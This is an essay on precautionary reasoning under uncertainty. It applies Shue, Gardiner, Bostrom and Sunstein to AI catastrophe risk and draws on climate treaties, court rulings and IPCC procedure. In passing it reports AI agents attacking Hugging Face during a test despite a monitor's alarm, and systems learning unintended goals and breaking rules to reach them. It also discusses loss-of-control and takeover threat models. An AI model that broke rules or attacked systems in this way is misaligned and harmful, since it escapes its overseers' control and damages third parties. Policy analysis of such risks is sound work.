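Rules that all look cautious can then disagree. Minimax regret, an alternative to maximin, favours the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available. The encyclopedia describes a dying lake that a chemical might save. The chemical might also be unnecessary or useless, and it would harm animals that drink the water. Suppose the lake's death counts as a loss of 12 units and the harm to animals as a loss of 5. Under maximin, we should leave the lake alone, because we could lose 17 units by adding the chemical but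 at most 12 by doing nothing. Under minimax regret, we should add it, because our regret could reach 7 units if we do nothing but only 5 if we add the chemical. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) uses examples from navigation to argue that precaution consists of many different practices, which nobody can rank from weak to strong.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that wanting to avoid risk is a better basis for precaution than disliking unknown probabilities. If this is right, two people with definite but different estimates of the danger from AI can both have reason to give bad outcomes extra weight, though they may still disagree about how much to give up to avoid them.

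### Shue's three conditions

The philosopher Henry Shue starts from the people who will have to live with the danger. Shue, in *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities*, asks how little we may decently spend when we are making the world more dangerous for others, not how much we would like to spend. He argues that we must act promptly and vigorously when three conditions hold:

- The possible losses are massive.
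- Scientists understand well how the losses would happen, and the conditions for them are accumulating.
- Prevention does not cost too much.

When Shue's conditions are met, we should ignore how far the probability of disaster exceeds some minimal level. *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* (Shue 2015) restates the argument and stresses that an unknown probability is not the same as a small one. Shue calls his second condition, threshold likelihood, an "anti-paranoia requirement" because it spares us from guarding against every disaster that someone can imagine. We should keep reducing the danger until further protection becomes far too expensive or we find compelling evidence that the disaster is improbable.

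The last chance to prevent a disaster can also pass long before the disaster begins. Shue's example is the West Antarctic ice sheet. On his reading of research from 2014, its collapse had already become irreversible, although it would probably take another 200 to 300 years. The title of one study he relied on was more cautious, describing collapse as "potentially under way". If Shue is right, people lost their chance to save the ice before most of them knew there was a problem.

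Climate change satisfies the first two conditions fairly clearly. The Greenland ice sheet holds enough water to raise the sea by 7 metres. Observations, theory, models and evidence from the Earth's distant past all link melting ice to carbon dioxide, which is still accumulating. Scientists cannot list every combination of air and water temperatures that would start an irreversible melt, but Shue thinks they don't need to. He imagines a placid man who punches people only if they imply that he is getting fat. You can avoid the punch by not mentioning his weight, even if you don't know what else affects his mood. Carbon emissions seem to be a necessary condition for several disasters, so cutting them reduces all those dangers.

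Shue admits that the cost of cutting emissions falls unfairly on people of working age today, because his own generation wasted decades. But if this is the last opportunity to make the cuts, they cannot leave them to their successors. He also thinks the burden is lighter than many people believe.

A catastrophe in which people lost control of powerful AI systems would be a massive loss, and it could happen only if someone built those systems. An electricity company can replace coal with wind or nuclear power, but a complete halt to advanced AI would remove most of its benefits along with the danger. A narrower restriction that covered only the most dangerous kind of system might keep most of those benefits if, as Carlsmith thought possible, specialised systems that make no broad plans can do most useful work.

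### Whether anyone understands how an AI catastrophe would happen

In a 2004 article, Gardiner distinguishes two ways of not knowing a probability. In his example of the first, he is offered a job in a city he knows nothing about. In his example of the second, he wonders whether his teenage daughter would be happy there, knowing that she makes friends easily but not whether she would meet anyone suitable. He places climate change in the second group because even sceptics mostly accepted the basic mechanism and argued about how much warming would come and when.

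AI falls somewhere between the two. Researchers understand some of the early steps of Carlsmith's argument quite well, because they have watched systems learn unintended goals and break rules to reach them. The later steps, in which a system seeks enough power to disempower humanity and succeeds, are much less certain.

The second half of Shue's threshold, that the conditions for the mechanism are accumulating, is easier to meet. Companies are building more capable systems, giving them more access to computers and money, and finding the systems' written reasoning harder to monitor. These trends support the argument only if the mechanism is real.

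Gardiner describes an abrupt change in the Atlantic currents about 12,700 years ago, when the region cooled by around 5°C in a single decade. Oceanographers can study that event and ask whether it could happen again. AI researchers have no past AI takeover to study, and the species that humans have driven extinct offer only a loose analogy.

AI meets Shue's threshold only partly for loss of control, and more fully for smaller disasters, such as AI-assisted cyber attacks, where people already understand how the damage happens. People may still have a duty to prevent a takeover, because Shue offers his conditions as sufficient for a duty, not necessary. His test does improve the argument, because people can run experiments on the disputed parts of a mechanism but not on a disputed probability of extinction.

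### What it would cost to wait

The philosopher Catriona McKinnon defends precaution on climate by comparing two bad futures. In "Unnecessary Expenditure", people spend money on a danger that never arrives. In "Methane Nightmare", they fail to act, and the Earth becomes barely habitable. She argues that justice between generations requires us to risk the first rather than the second. Her comparison works less well for AI, because too much caution might lead to deaths as well as wasted money.

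In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the strongest case that waiting does serious harm. He uses "superintelligence" loosely for AI far more capable than people, and expects that it could cure diseases and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day while it is delayed. He compares developing it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and counts only the interests of people already alive.

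In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if all goes well. The second figure assumes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching the system carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

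Waiting is worthwhile in the model if researchers use the time to reduce the danger quickly enough. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for people alive today, before any discounting of later years:

| Reduction in risk per year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

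The model overstates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5 per cent, dies each year, so that people live an average of 40 more years. But most people are not yet old, and only about 62 million die each year (170,000 a day), which is less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population. If safety work reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year, some delay is worthwhile under his formula only when the initial risk is above about 19 per cent. With the actual death rate, that threshold falls to about 6 per cent.

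The model also treats a chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing a share of people for certain. Bostrom notes that *x* could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The model would then justify killing 97 per cent of people so that the remaining 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anybody would accept. A surgical patient also consents to the operation, whereas a launch would endanger people who had not consented. Bostrom acknowledges that old and sick people have more to gain from an early launch than young and healthy people, but all of them would face the same danger. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, describes the race to superintelligence as a threat to his own chances of surviving from age 58 to 65, and calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

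Leaving out future generations matters even more. Suppose superintelligence would have saved all 62 million people who die during a one-year delay. To save as many existing lives as are lost, the delay must lower the probability of extinction by about three quarters of a percentage point. If we also count the 4 billion future lives that Thorstad's arithmetic gives if humanity faces a high risk in every century, half a percentage point is enough. With 10¹⁶ future lives, about six in a billion is enough. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely, a perspective that his new paper explicitly leaves aside.

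Applying Shue's cost condition therefore requires an estimate of the disputed probability. A three-month pause would have to lower the risk by about 0.2 percentage points for existing people to gain as much as they lose from it. That is half the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent and about a sixteenth of the experts' 3 per cent. The pause may seem excessive to someone who accepts the lower estimate but not to someone who accepts the higher one.

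Some forms of restraint sacrifice less than this. A government can require a company to test its newest system before release without taking existing AI tools away from hospitals. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a dangerous system exists and researchers can study it, so he favours moving quickly up to that point and then pausing for months or a few years. This timing makes sense if researchers can contain the system. But the Hugging Face attack came from a system that was not yet on sale, so a pause before release would not have prevented it.

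### When precaution has dangers of its own

Bostrom lists many ways a pause in AI development could go wrong. Research might move to secret military programmes, countries might accuse each other of cheating and go to war, or a government might acquire dictatorial powers to enforce the rules. A principle that forbids dangerous actions might therefore forbid the pause too.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection to precaution in general in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argues that a strong precautionary principle is "literally paralyzing", because regulation, inaction and everything in between all carry some risk. A strict drug regulator protects patients from unsafe medicines but also delays good ones. He thinks people overlook this because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, focus on dangers that come easily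 to mind, and assume nature is safer than technology. All three habits could make someone think of a rogue AI more readily than of the patients whom a better medicine would have saved.

Sunstein accepts that governments should sometimes pay to prevent an unlikely disaster, and according to the encyclopedia he has proposed stronger principles with a narrower scope. His objection applies best to a rule that any possible harm can trigger. Most versions of the precautionary principle require a severe and credible danger, and the dangers of acting and not acting are often unequal. But limiting the rule to serious threats only partly answers his objection, because a precaution can also be a serious threat.

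Steel answers that a precautionary principle has three adjustable parts, which specify how bad the harm must be, how much we must know about it, and what we should do. However these are set, uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. The response must also be proportional, which Steel divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test.

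A rule that nobody may do anything that could plausibly cause a catastrophe would forbid training a powerful AI system. It would also forbid a worldwide ban on such training if enforcing the ban could plausibly cause a war. A government following this rule could not consistently justify the ban, so it would have to demand better evidence before applying the rule. If it required a well-understood mechanism and signs that the conditions were appearing, it would then have to compare the evidence for an AI takeover with the evidence that the ban would lead to war. Independent testing is much easier to justify consistently, but the testers must contain the system properly, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test.

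Steel's method keeps precaution from paralysing decisions, but makes it less independent of probability, because a government still has to judge which dangers are plausible. The method also tends to favour modest measures, because drastic ones usually bring serious dangers. If AI is as dangerous as Soares thinks, modest measures may be inadequate.

### Duties that sceptics can accept

Investigation is the easiest duty to defend to people with very different estimates. In the earlier example, a measure costs 1 unit and saves 3 units if the experts are right about the risk, but only 0.38 if the superforecasters are. A sceptical government that gives the experts a one in ten chance of being right expects the measure to save about 0.64 units, so it rejects it. If research could reveal which estimate was correct, the government would adopt the measure only if the experts were right, which gives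 it a one in ten chance of a net gain of 2 units. It should therefore pay up to 0.2 units for the research.

A worried government that gives the experts a nine in ten chance of being right would already take the measure. Research would save it 0.62 units in only one case in ten, so it should pay up to about 0.06 units. The sceptic here has more reason to pay for research than the worried government does. Real research is much less decisive, and even the best questions in the 2023 project with sceptics and concerned experts would have settled little of their disagreement. But the example shows that a sceptic who admits some chance of being wrong can have a reason to investigate.

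According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall wants a precautionary remedy to produce evidence about the danger as well as protect against it. The more evidence a remedy is likely to produce, the less evidence we need before starting it. Testing a new AI model in stages meets this standard better than waiting does.

Requiring companies to provide reasonable evidence that their products are safe also gives them a reason to research the dangers. If regulators must instead prove that a product is dangerous, its maker may prefer not to find out. Companies would not have to provide absolute proof of safety, which none could supply, and opponents can share the burden by giving some evidence of serious harm before restrictions apply.

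A duty to disclose follows from the duty to investigate, because other people can't use evidence that a company keeps to itself. If OpenAI had been required to report the alarm its monitoring tool raised before the Hugging Face attack, outsiders could have objected to continuing the evaluation. Some findings would help attackers, so companies may need to give those to a regulator in confidence.

Keeping choices reversible protects people whether a decision turns out to be too permissive or too strict. A company can release a system to a few users first, keep the ability to withdraw it, and avoid making a power grid depend on it. If the company publishes the system's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, it cannot recall the copies. Restrictions can also be hard to reverse. Bostrom warns that a short pause could turn into a permanent ban, so a government that values reversibility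 should give any pause an end date or review it regularly. Even a temporary pause could lead to irreversible deaths by delaying treatments.

The case for these duties is fairly strong whether the risk of extinction is 0.38 or 3 per cent, but the most extreme sceptics need other reasons to accept them. If we count only people alive today, at $5,000 a life, Thorstad's estimate of one in five million would justify spending less than $1 million to cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. The risk of smaller disasters is a better reason. Superforecasters doubted that AI would cause extinction but thought a smaller AI disaster by 2050 likely, so someone who finds extinction fanciful can still support testing and disclosure to guard against smaller disasters.

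### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Evidence accumulates faster about harms that are easy to measure or have happened before, and AI companies control much of the information. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first AI regulations to help people identify and study risks, and propose 15 goals for doing so.

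In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that scientific understanding should guide policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence, for example through testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring after release and legal protection for independent researchers. They do not recommend simply waiting for proof. Casper and colleagues largely agree with them on these measures but worry more about evidence that arrives too late, while Bommasani and colleagues worry more about policy based on hype.

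In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that governments should make society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb and recover from harm. A hospital with good backups and well-trained staff will cope better with a cyber attack whether or not the attacker used AI. The encyclopedia calls such measures "dual purpose" because they bring benefits even if the danger that prompted them never appears. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands because they think this would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

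Resilience is worth building against many kinds of misuse. It would help much less against a system that could disable the institutions people need for recovery, and a worried expert would point out that nobody could recover from extinction. The choice between resilience and restricting access is therefore difficult. Publishing a model's weights can help defenders find weaknesses, but if the model turns out to be very dangerous, its developer can't withdraw them. More research may clarify how much openness helps defenders and attackers. Until then, governments have to choose which mistake they would rather risk, and they can't make that choice from evidence alone.

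### Doubt and alarm without a benchmark

Anyone who opposes a costly rule can say it needs more evidence. In the climate debate, outsiders could check that claim against what the great majority of relevant scientists accepted. The American political consultant Frank Luntz, whom Gardiner quotes, advised opponents of climate policy to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue", because public opinion would change if people thought the science was settled. After decades of research, a politician who followed this advice could still fool voters, but a journalist could show that the doubt had little basis.

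This benchmark left some questions open, so a person could accept human-caused warming and still honestly doubt an estimate of its cost. Gardiner also warns about selective attention, as when politicians dwell on uncertainty or on calculations with high discount rates and pass over the scientific consensus. Outsiders can spot this because they know what the politicians have left out.

Experts do not agree about the risk of an AI catastrophe as they do about climate change. A developer who doubts the danger may profit from that doubt, but some independent experts share it. An established company might also exaggerate the danger to win rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and a researcher might do so to attract funding. Sunstein gives an older example of self-serving alarm, in which European farmers appealed to precaution to keep out American competitors with genetically modified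 crops.

A person with a financial interest can still have good evidence, so checking whether someone applies the same standard to opposite claims is more useful than looking only at motives. A developer who dismisses extinction as speculation but promises investors that AI will cure every disease accepts one distant forecast and rejects another. An activist who trusts a pessimistic survey should explain why an optimistic one with similar flaws deserves less weight.

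Anyone who appeals to uncertainty should accept that outcomes could be worse than expected as well as better. Gardiner makes this point about climate feedbacks, where the difference could be large in either direction. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with the philosopher, lists mistakes that include treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. It is also a mistake to treat "we don't know" as evidence that disaster is likely.

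We can also ask people what would change their minds, as the organisers of the 2023 project did. Their answers can be insincere, and such tests will catch inconsistency more often than bad faith. Behaviour is harder to fake, and a company that asks for more evidence can let independent researchers examine its systems. If it keeps them out while calling the danger unproven, it is helping to preserve the uncertainty its argument relies on.

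## How climate treaties and courts used science before and after agreement

Governments have twice accepted duties to protect the atmosphere before scientists had settled some of the main facts. In 1987 they signed a treaty to limit ozone-destroying gases, and in 1992 they signed one on climate change. Courts later began to hold governments to the climate duty, relying heavily on the scientific consensus that had formed since then.

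### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were damaging it. Sunlight breaks the gases apart there and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The size of the effect remained very uncertain. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent.

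Governments agreed on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. According to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, the convention provided for research, cooperation and monitoring but did not control CFCs, which disappointed many people. Two months later, British scientists reported in *Nature* that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring, which no model had predicted.

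The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) describes that report as finding that CFCs were to blame. The British team suspected chlorine, but other scientists thought that changing winds or solar activity might explain the ozone hole. Much of the decisive evidence came from research aircraft that flew into the hole in August and September 1987 and found the least ozone where a reactive form of chlorine was most abundant. The researchers announced their first results about two weeks after 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September.

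The signatories agreed to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. In the preamble they said they were determined to protect the ozone layer "by taking precautionary measures". They already had a well-studied account of how CFCs could destroy ozone, and they did not need to know what had caused the Antarctic hole. Their position was therefore close to Shue's second condition, which requires people to understand how a harm would happen but not to know its probability.

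They also had practical reasons to agree. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont, the largest producer, had a quarter of the CFC market and in 1980 patented a way to make the leading substitute. The patent made a future without CFCs easier to imagine, though it didn't mean the substitute was ready for sale. Within the US government, the Council of Economic Advisers helped win over a divided cabinet. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, so members could put pressure on outsiders without first proving to them that the chemistry was right.

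India and China held back from joining because substitutes would be expensive. EBSCO's *U.N. Agreement Protects Ozone Layer* credits a fund paid for by richer countries with persuading reluctant developing countries to join. In June 1990, 93 countries agreed in London to ban production of most ozone-destroying chemicals. By then scientists had established that chlorine from CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the treaty made it easy to tighten the limits as evidence improved. Governments had accepted the duty and begun to enforce it through trade before the scientific consensus was complete, so the consensus mainly helped show how much the duty required.

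### The 1992 climate convention

In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC was certain that human emissions were adding greenhouse gases to the air and that this would warm the planet. It was much less sure that this warming could already be detected. Temperatures had risen by about as much as they might have risen naturally, and the IPCC thought unequivocal detection was unlikely for a decade or more.

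Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change on 9 May 1992 without waiting for that detection. Under Article 3.1, they should protect the climate "for the benefit of present and future generations of humankind". Under Article 3.3, they should not treat a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay precautions against threats of serious or irreversible damage, although these precautions should be cost-effective.

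This is good evidence that governments can accept a duty to future people before anyone has clearly observed the harm. It is weaker evidence that they can do so without any consensus, because the IPCC had already agreed on the mechanism and on a range for climate sensitivity. It had also found that most current emissions came from industrialised countries, and governments included a similar finding in the convention's preamble to explain why those countries should act first.

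The convention was also easy to accept because it required little. Its objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but it gave no country a binding limit on emissions. The United States was the first industrialised nation to ratify it, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate*. Governments added binding targets for developed countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The evidence was stronger by then, as the IPCC had reported in 1995 that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. American politicians were nevertheless less willing to accept binding targets than they had been to accept the convention. President Bill Clinton signed the protocol in 1998, but the Senate opposed it and his successor rejected it.

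Gardiner may be right that the convention's promise added little to the moral reasons for protecting later generations, but it gave judges a text they could cite.

### How Germany's Constitutional Court used a carbon budget

Germany's Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019 required the country to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. It set yearly limits for each part of the economy through 2030 and left the government to decide in 2025 on limits for later years. Several groups challenged the act, including young Germans such as the activist Luisa Neubauer, after whom the case is usually named. In its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court reasoned from a temperature limit to the quantity of carbon dioxide that could still be emitted, and then to how that quantity would affect people's future freedom.

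The judges began with Article 20a of the German constitution, which requires the state to protect the natural conditions that life depends on, for present and future generations. The court held that this includes a duty to stop global warming at some limit. Parliament had already based the act on the 2015 Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C, so the court did not have to choose the limit itself.

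To compare a temperature limit with emissions allowed in tonnes, the judges then used the IPCC's carbon budgets. The IPCC had estimated that, from 2018, the world could emit another 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for a 67 per cent chance of staying below 1.5°C, or 1,170 billion tonnes for the same chance of staying below 2°C. An expert council that advises the German government had calculated that Germany's share was 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. It chose a limit of 1.75°C, again with a 67 per cent chance, and based the share on Germany's 1.1 per cent of the world's population.

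The act allowed Germany to emit about 7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2030, including a little over 6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That would leave about half a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for all later years. The limits for 2030 came to 543 million tonnes of greenhouse gases, including about 480 million of carbon dioxide, so at that rate the remainder would last little more than a year. It would run out sooner if emissions from aviation, shipping and changes in land use, which the act's limits left out, were counted.

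This did not prove that the limits up to 2030 were illegal. The IPCC had warned that uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds could by itself raise or lower the global budget by 400 billion tonnes, almost as much as the whole budget for 1.5°C. Dividing the budget by population was also only one way to share it among countries. The German government accepted the IPCC's estimates as a fair account of the science but thought them too uncertain to support any conclusion. The court answered that the true budget could just as well be smaller than the estimate, and that parliament must take account of sufficiently reliable signs of serious or irreversible harm. But the court could not use 6.7 billion tonnes as an exact legal limit, and the emissions allowed by the act came close to that figure without exceeding it.

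The judges also found no breach of the state's duty to protect life and health. The complainants won on the less obvious ground of freedom. The Ecologic Institute (2021) stresses that the judges were deciding whether the act violated fundamental rights, not whether German climate policy was good.

Almost everything people do still causes emissions, including heating a home, travelling to work and buying clothes. Once the budget runs out, the constitution will require the state to restrict such activities severely. Each tonne the act allowed before 2030 therefore reduced the complainants' freedom afterwards. The state had to justify this under the principle of proportionality, which forbids unreasonable burdens on people's rights. The court held that one generation may not use up much of the budget while making only small cuts in emissions if this leaves the next with drastic cuts and serious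 losses of freedom.

Nobody could know whether the cuts after 2030 would be unbearable, but the Federal Constitutional Court thought the risk was large enough to require precautions. Businesses and households needed to know how fast emissions would have to fall so they could develop alternatives in time. The act specified too little about the years after 2030, and the court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to correct this.

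Parliament acted sooner and did more than the court had ordered. The judges had left the 2030 target in force, but a revised act raised the required emissions cut from 55 to 65 per cent and took effect on 31 August 2021, according to University College Cork's *Neubauer, et al. v. Germany*. The ruling only partly explains the new target, since politicians chose it.

The legal argument did not depend on an accurate estimate of the carbon budget, because if the total is fixed, emitting more now leaves less for later, whatever the total is. Consensus on that relationship, and on the IPCC as a source both the complainants and the government trusted, helped make the duty enforceable. That consensus was much less useful for determining how much Germany had to cut emissions by 2030.

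*Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity* argues that the court could have gone further by combining a population-based share of the world's carbon budget with a temperature goal strict enough to avoid tipping points. That would have produced a firmer number, but the IPCC cannot measure what share is fair, so the judges would have had to make a political choice that the constitution largely leaves to parliament. The article also points out that the rights at issue belonged to people already alive. A German born in 2060 benefits from the ruling because their interests happen to align with those of today's teenagers.

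### The International Court of Justice and due diligence

The International Court of Justice, the main UN court for disputes between states, used the same science to interpret duties that apply worldwide. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked it what states must do to protect the climate for present and future generations. The court replied on 23 July 2025 with an advisory opinion, which carries great legal weight but does not bind states.

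The court based much of its answer on customary international law, which arises from the general practice of states and applies even to those that have not signed a particular treaty. Under this law, states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. They must act with due diligence, using all the means at their disposal, but they are not required to succeed. More probable or more serious harm calls for greater care, and the care required also depends on what a country can afford.

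The court relied on the IPCC's findings for most of its facts, noting that the participating states and organisations agreed that they were the best available science. It concluded that the risk to the climate was "indisputably established" and that the standard of care was therefore stringent. Foster points out in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* that scientific information is one of several elements that determine this standard. A poor country that lacks the means to obtain or act on the science may not be at fault for failing to take preventive measures.

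Under this stringent standard, governments must have laws and enforcement designed to achieve "deep, rapid, and sustained" cuts in emissions, and these must cover private companies as well as public bodies. Governments must also assess the effects of major projects, consult other states where necessary, and do more if new research shows that the danger is greater. The court rejected some governments' argument that each country could put whatever it liked in its national plan under the Paris Agreement. It held that each plan must reflect the country's highest possible ambition, and that together the plans must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

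The court did not make the duty itself depend on a consensus. States must also respond to "plausible indications of potential risks" and actively seek the information they need to judge how likely and how serious a harm is. The consensus raised the standard of care and made it hard for any government to claim that it did not know about the danger. It did not establish how many tonnes each country could emit, and the court gave only general guidance on that question.

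A state can break its obligations even if no one proves damage, but a country seeking compensation must show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and its loss. Scientists can often show that warming has made a type of event, such as a heatwave, more likely. The country must still show how much of its loss was caused by another state's wrongful conduct. The court thought this difficult but possible, partly because researchers can calculate each country's contribution to total emissions.

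Two other international courts, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, have given advisory opinions on climate change since 2024. IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026) notes that all three courts relied mainly on the IPCC and agreed that deep and rapid emissions cuts are needed. Their agreement adds legal weight, but it does not independently confirm the science, since they used the same reports.

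### Strong consensus and rising emissions

Agreement among scientists and judges has not stopped emissions from growing. Of the carbon dioxide that people emitted between 1850 and 2019, 42 per cent has come since 1990, the year of the IPCC's first report. Average yearly greenhouse gas emissions were higher in the 2010s than in any earlier decade on record. Emissions might have been higher still without the treaties, but governments can accept the evidence and their duty to act on it, and still fail to do so.

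A government can also withdraw. On 7 January 2026 the United States announced that it was leaving 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the climate convention, according to Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026). It completed its exit from the Paris Agreement the same month, according to E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (2026). Its formal withdrawal from the convention is dated 27 February 2026 and takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to a United Nations notice (2026), so it remains a party until then. Leaving the convention will not release it from customary law, but no international court can easily make it comply.

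The administration has also moved to repeal the endangerment finding, the Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten the health and welfare of current and future generations. Federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles depend on this finding. When the agency proposed the repeal in 2025, it questioned some of the science, but its main argument was legal, and better evidence could not answer it. The agency argued that Congress had never authorized it to regulate these gases in order to address global climate change.

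The ozone and climate cases differ more in the cost of acting than in the quality of the science. Governments began to phase out CFCs on weaker evidence than they now have about carbon dioxide, because only a few companies made the gases and people could keep using refrigerators. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions costs more because almost everyone uses fossil fuels. Scientific consensus makes unreasonable doubt easier to expose, but governments can still find other ways to avoid duties they consider too expensive.

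### What a court would lack in a case about AI

If young people asked a court to rule that their government was letting AI companies impose too much risk on their future, the court would have some existing law to apply. In a 1949 case about mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states, and that principle is not confined to pollution. The German judges based part of their reasoning on a 1978 ruling about a nuclear reactor, a technology whose worst accidents could also only be estimated at the time. Under that ruling, if a law accepts a risk of serious harm to people's rights, the state may have to minimize the risk.

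The court would have no agreed goal like the Paris temperature limit. Parliament could set one, for example by making it illegal to allow more than a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction from AI by 2050. Judges would then have to decide whether the country was complying. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate for that date was 0.03 per cent, well within the limit, while the AI experts' was 1.1 per cent, eleven times the limit. Each side could call respectable witnesses, and the court would have no source that both sides accepted.

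The German carbon budget was also very uncertain, so a wide range of estimates would not by itself defeat an AI case. The greater difficulty is that AI has nothing like a carbon budget. Training a powerful AI system does not use up a known share of a fixed safety allowance, and it might make later systems safer if researchers learned enough from it. Judges in an AI case therefore could not show, as the German court did, that what is permitted now must impose a burden later.

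The victim of an AI incident might be able to prove who caused the damage more easily than an island state can prove who flooded its coast. Every country contributes to warming, but when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, investigators could trace the attack to systems run by a single company. Easier proof would not help with extinction, because there would be no survivors for a court to compensate.

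A court could still enforce the parts of due diligence that don't depend on an agreed probability of harm. It could require a government to investigate plausible dangers, make companies assess their systems before using them, and warn other countries of serious risks. If the government ignored evidence of AI agents attacking computers without instructions, judges could find it careless without deciding whether such agents might end civilisation. They would find it much harder to decide whether a government had accepted too much risk by allowing development to continue after a proper investigation.

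## How the IPCC reaches agreement and states uncertainty

The German and international judges could rely on the IPCC's reports because the governments involved already accepted them as a fair account of the science. Governments accept the reports partly because they help produce them. Scientists write the text, but governments decide at the start what it will cover and review the summary at the end.

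### Writing and approving a report

Member governments first agree on a report's outline, schedule and budget. They and some observer organisations nominate experts, and the IPCC's elected Bureau chooses the authors, trying to balance regions, disciplines and points of view. The authors, who are unpaid, assess existing research. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), they must set out competing views that have significant scientific support, along with the arguments for them.

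Outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment on the first draft. Experts and governments then get at least eight weeks to comment on the second. The IPCC later publishes the comments with the authors' replies. According to an IPCC infographic by Corinne Beurtey, 234 authors assessed about 14,000 publications for the 2021 report on physical science, and reviewers sent them about 78,000 comments.

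Governments discussed each line of the 30-page summary for policymakers in a session that ran from 26 July to 6 August, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021). They accepted the full report, about 2,500 pages, without discussing each line. A summary has to be consistent with the chapters behind it. Scientists can veto changes that do not reflect the scientific consensus, as Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*.

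A government that still disagrees can put its objection on record. In *Aspiring to consensus*, a talk he gave as the IPCC's chair, Skea (2025) cites a 2007 footnote in which Austria rejected a sentence about the potential of nuclear power. In 2018 the United States did not block a report on 1.5°C of warming but declared that approving the summary did not mean endorsing all its findings.

This procedure gives the reports scientific authority, because specialists write them and others check them for mistakes. It also gives them political authority, because a government that has gone through every sentence of a summary cannot easily dismiss it later as the work of activists. The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which had just seven members, lasted from 1986 to 1990, and few people remember it. That is only one case, but it fits the idea that governments pay more attention to an assessment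 they have helped to make.

Governments get a good deal of influence in return. *Politics of approval* describes how they use the outline, nominations, reviews and final session to shape a report's contents. Scientists can block false statements but cannot stop governments from removing material that is accurate. One draft summary in 2014 had charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. Governments removed them, although they stayed in the longer technical summary.

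The procedure is also slow. Governments had until October 2017 to nominate authors for the 2021 report. The IPCC chose the authors in January 2018, and governments approved the summary three and a half years later.

### Confidence and likelihood

The IPCC uses two scales to say how sure its authors are, both set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The first, confidence, runs from very low to very high. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings. Confidence is a judgement of how well a finding is supported, so "medium confidence" does not mean a 50 per cent chance.

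The second scale is likelihood, which authors use when they can estimate a probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
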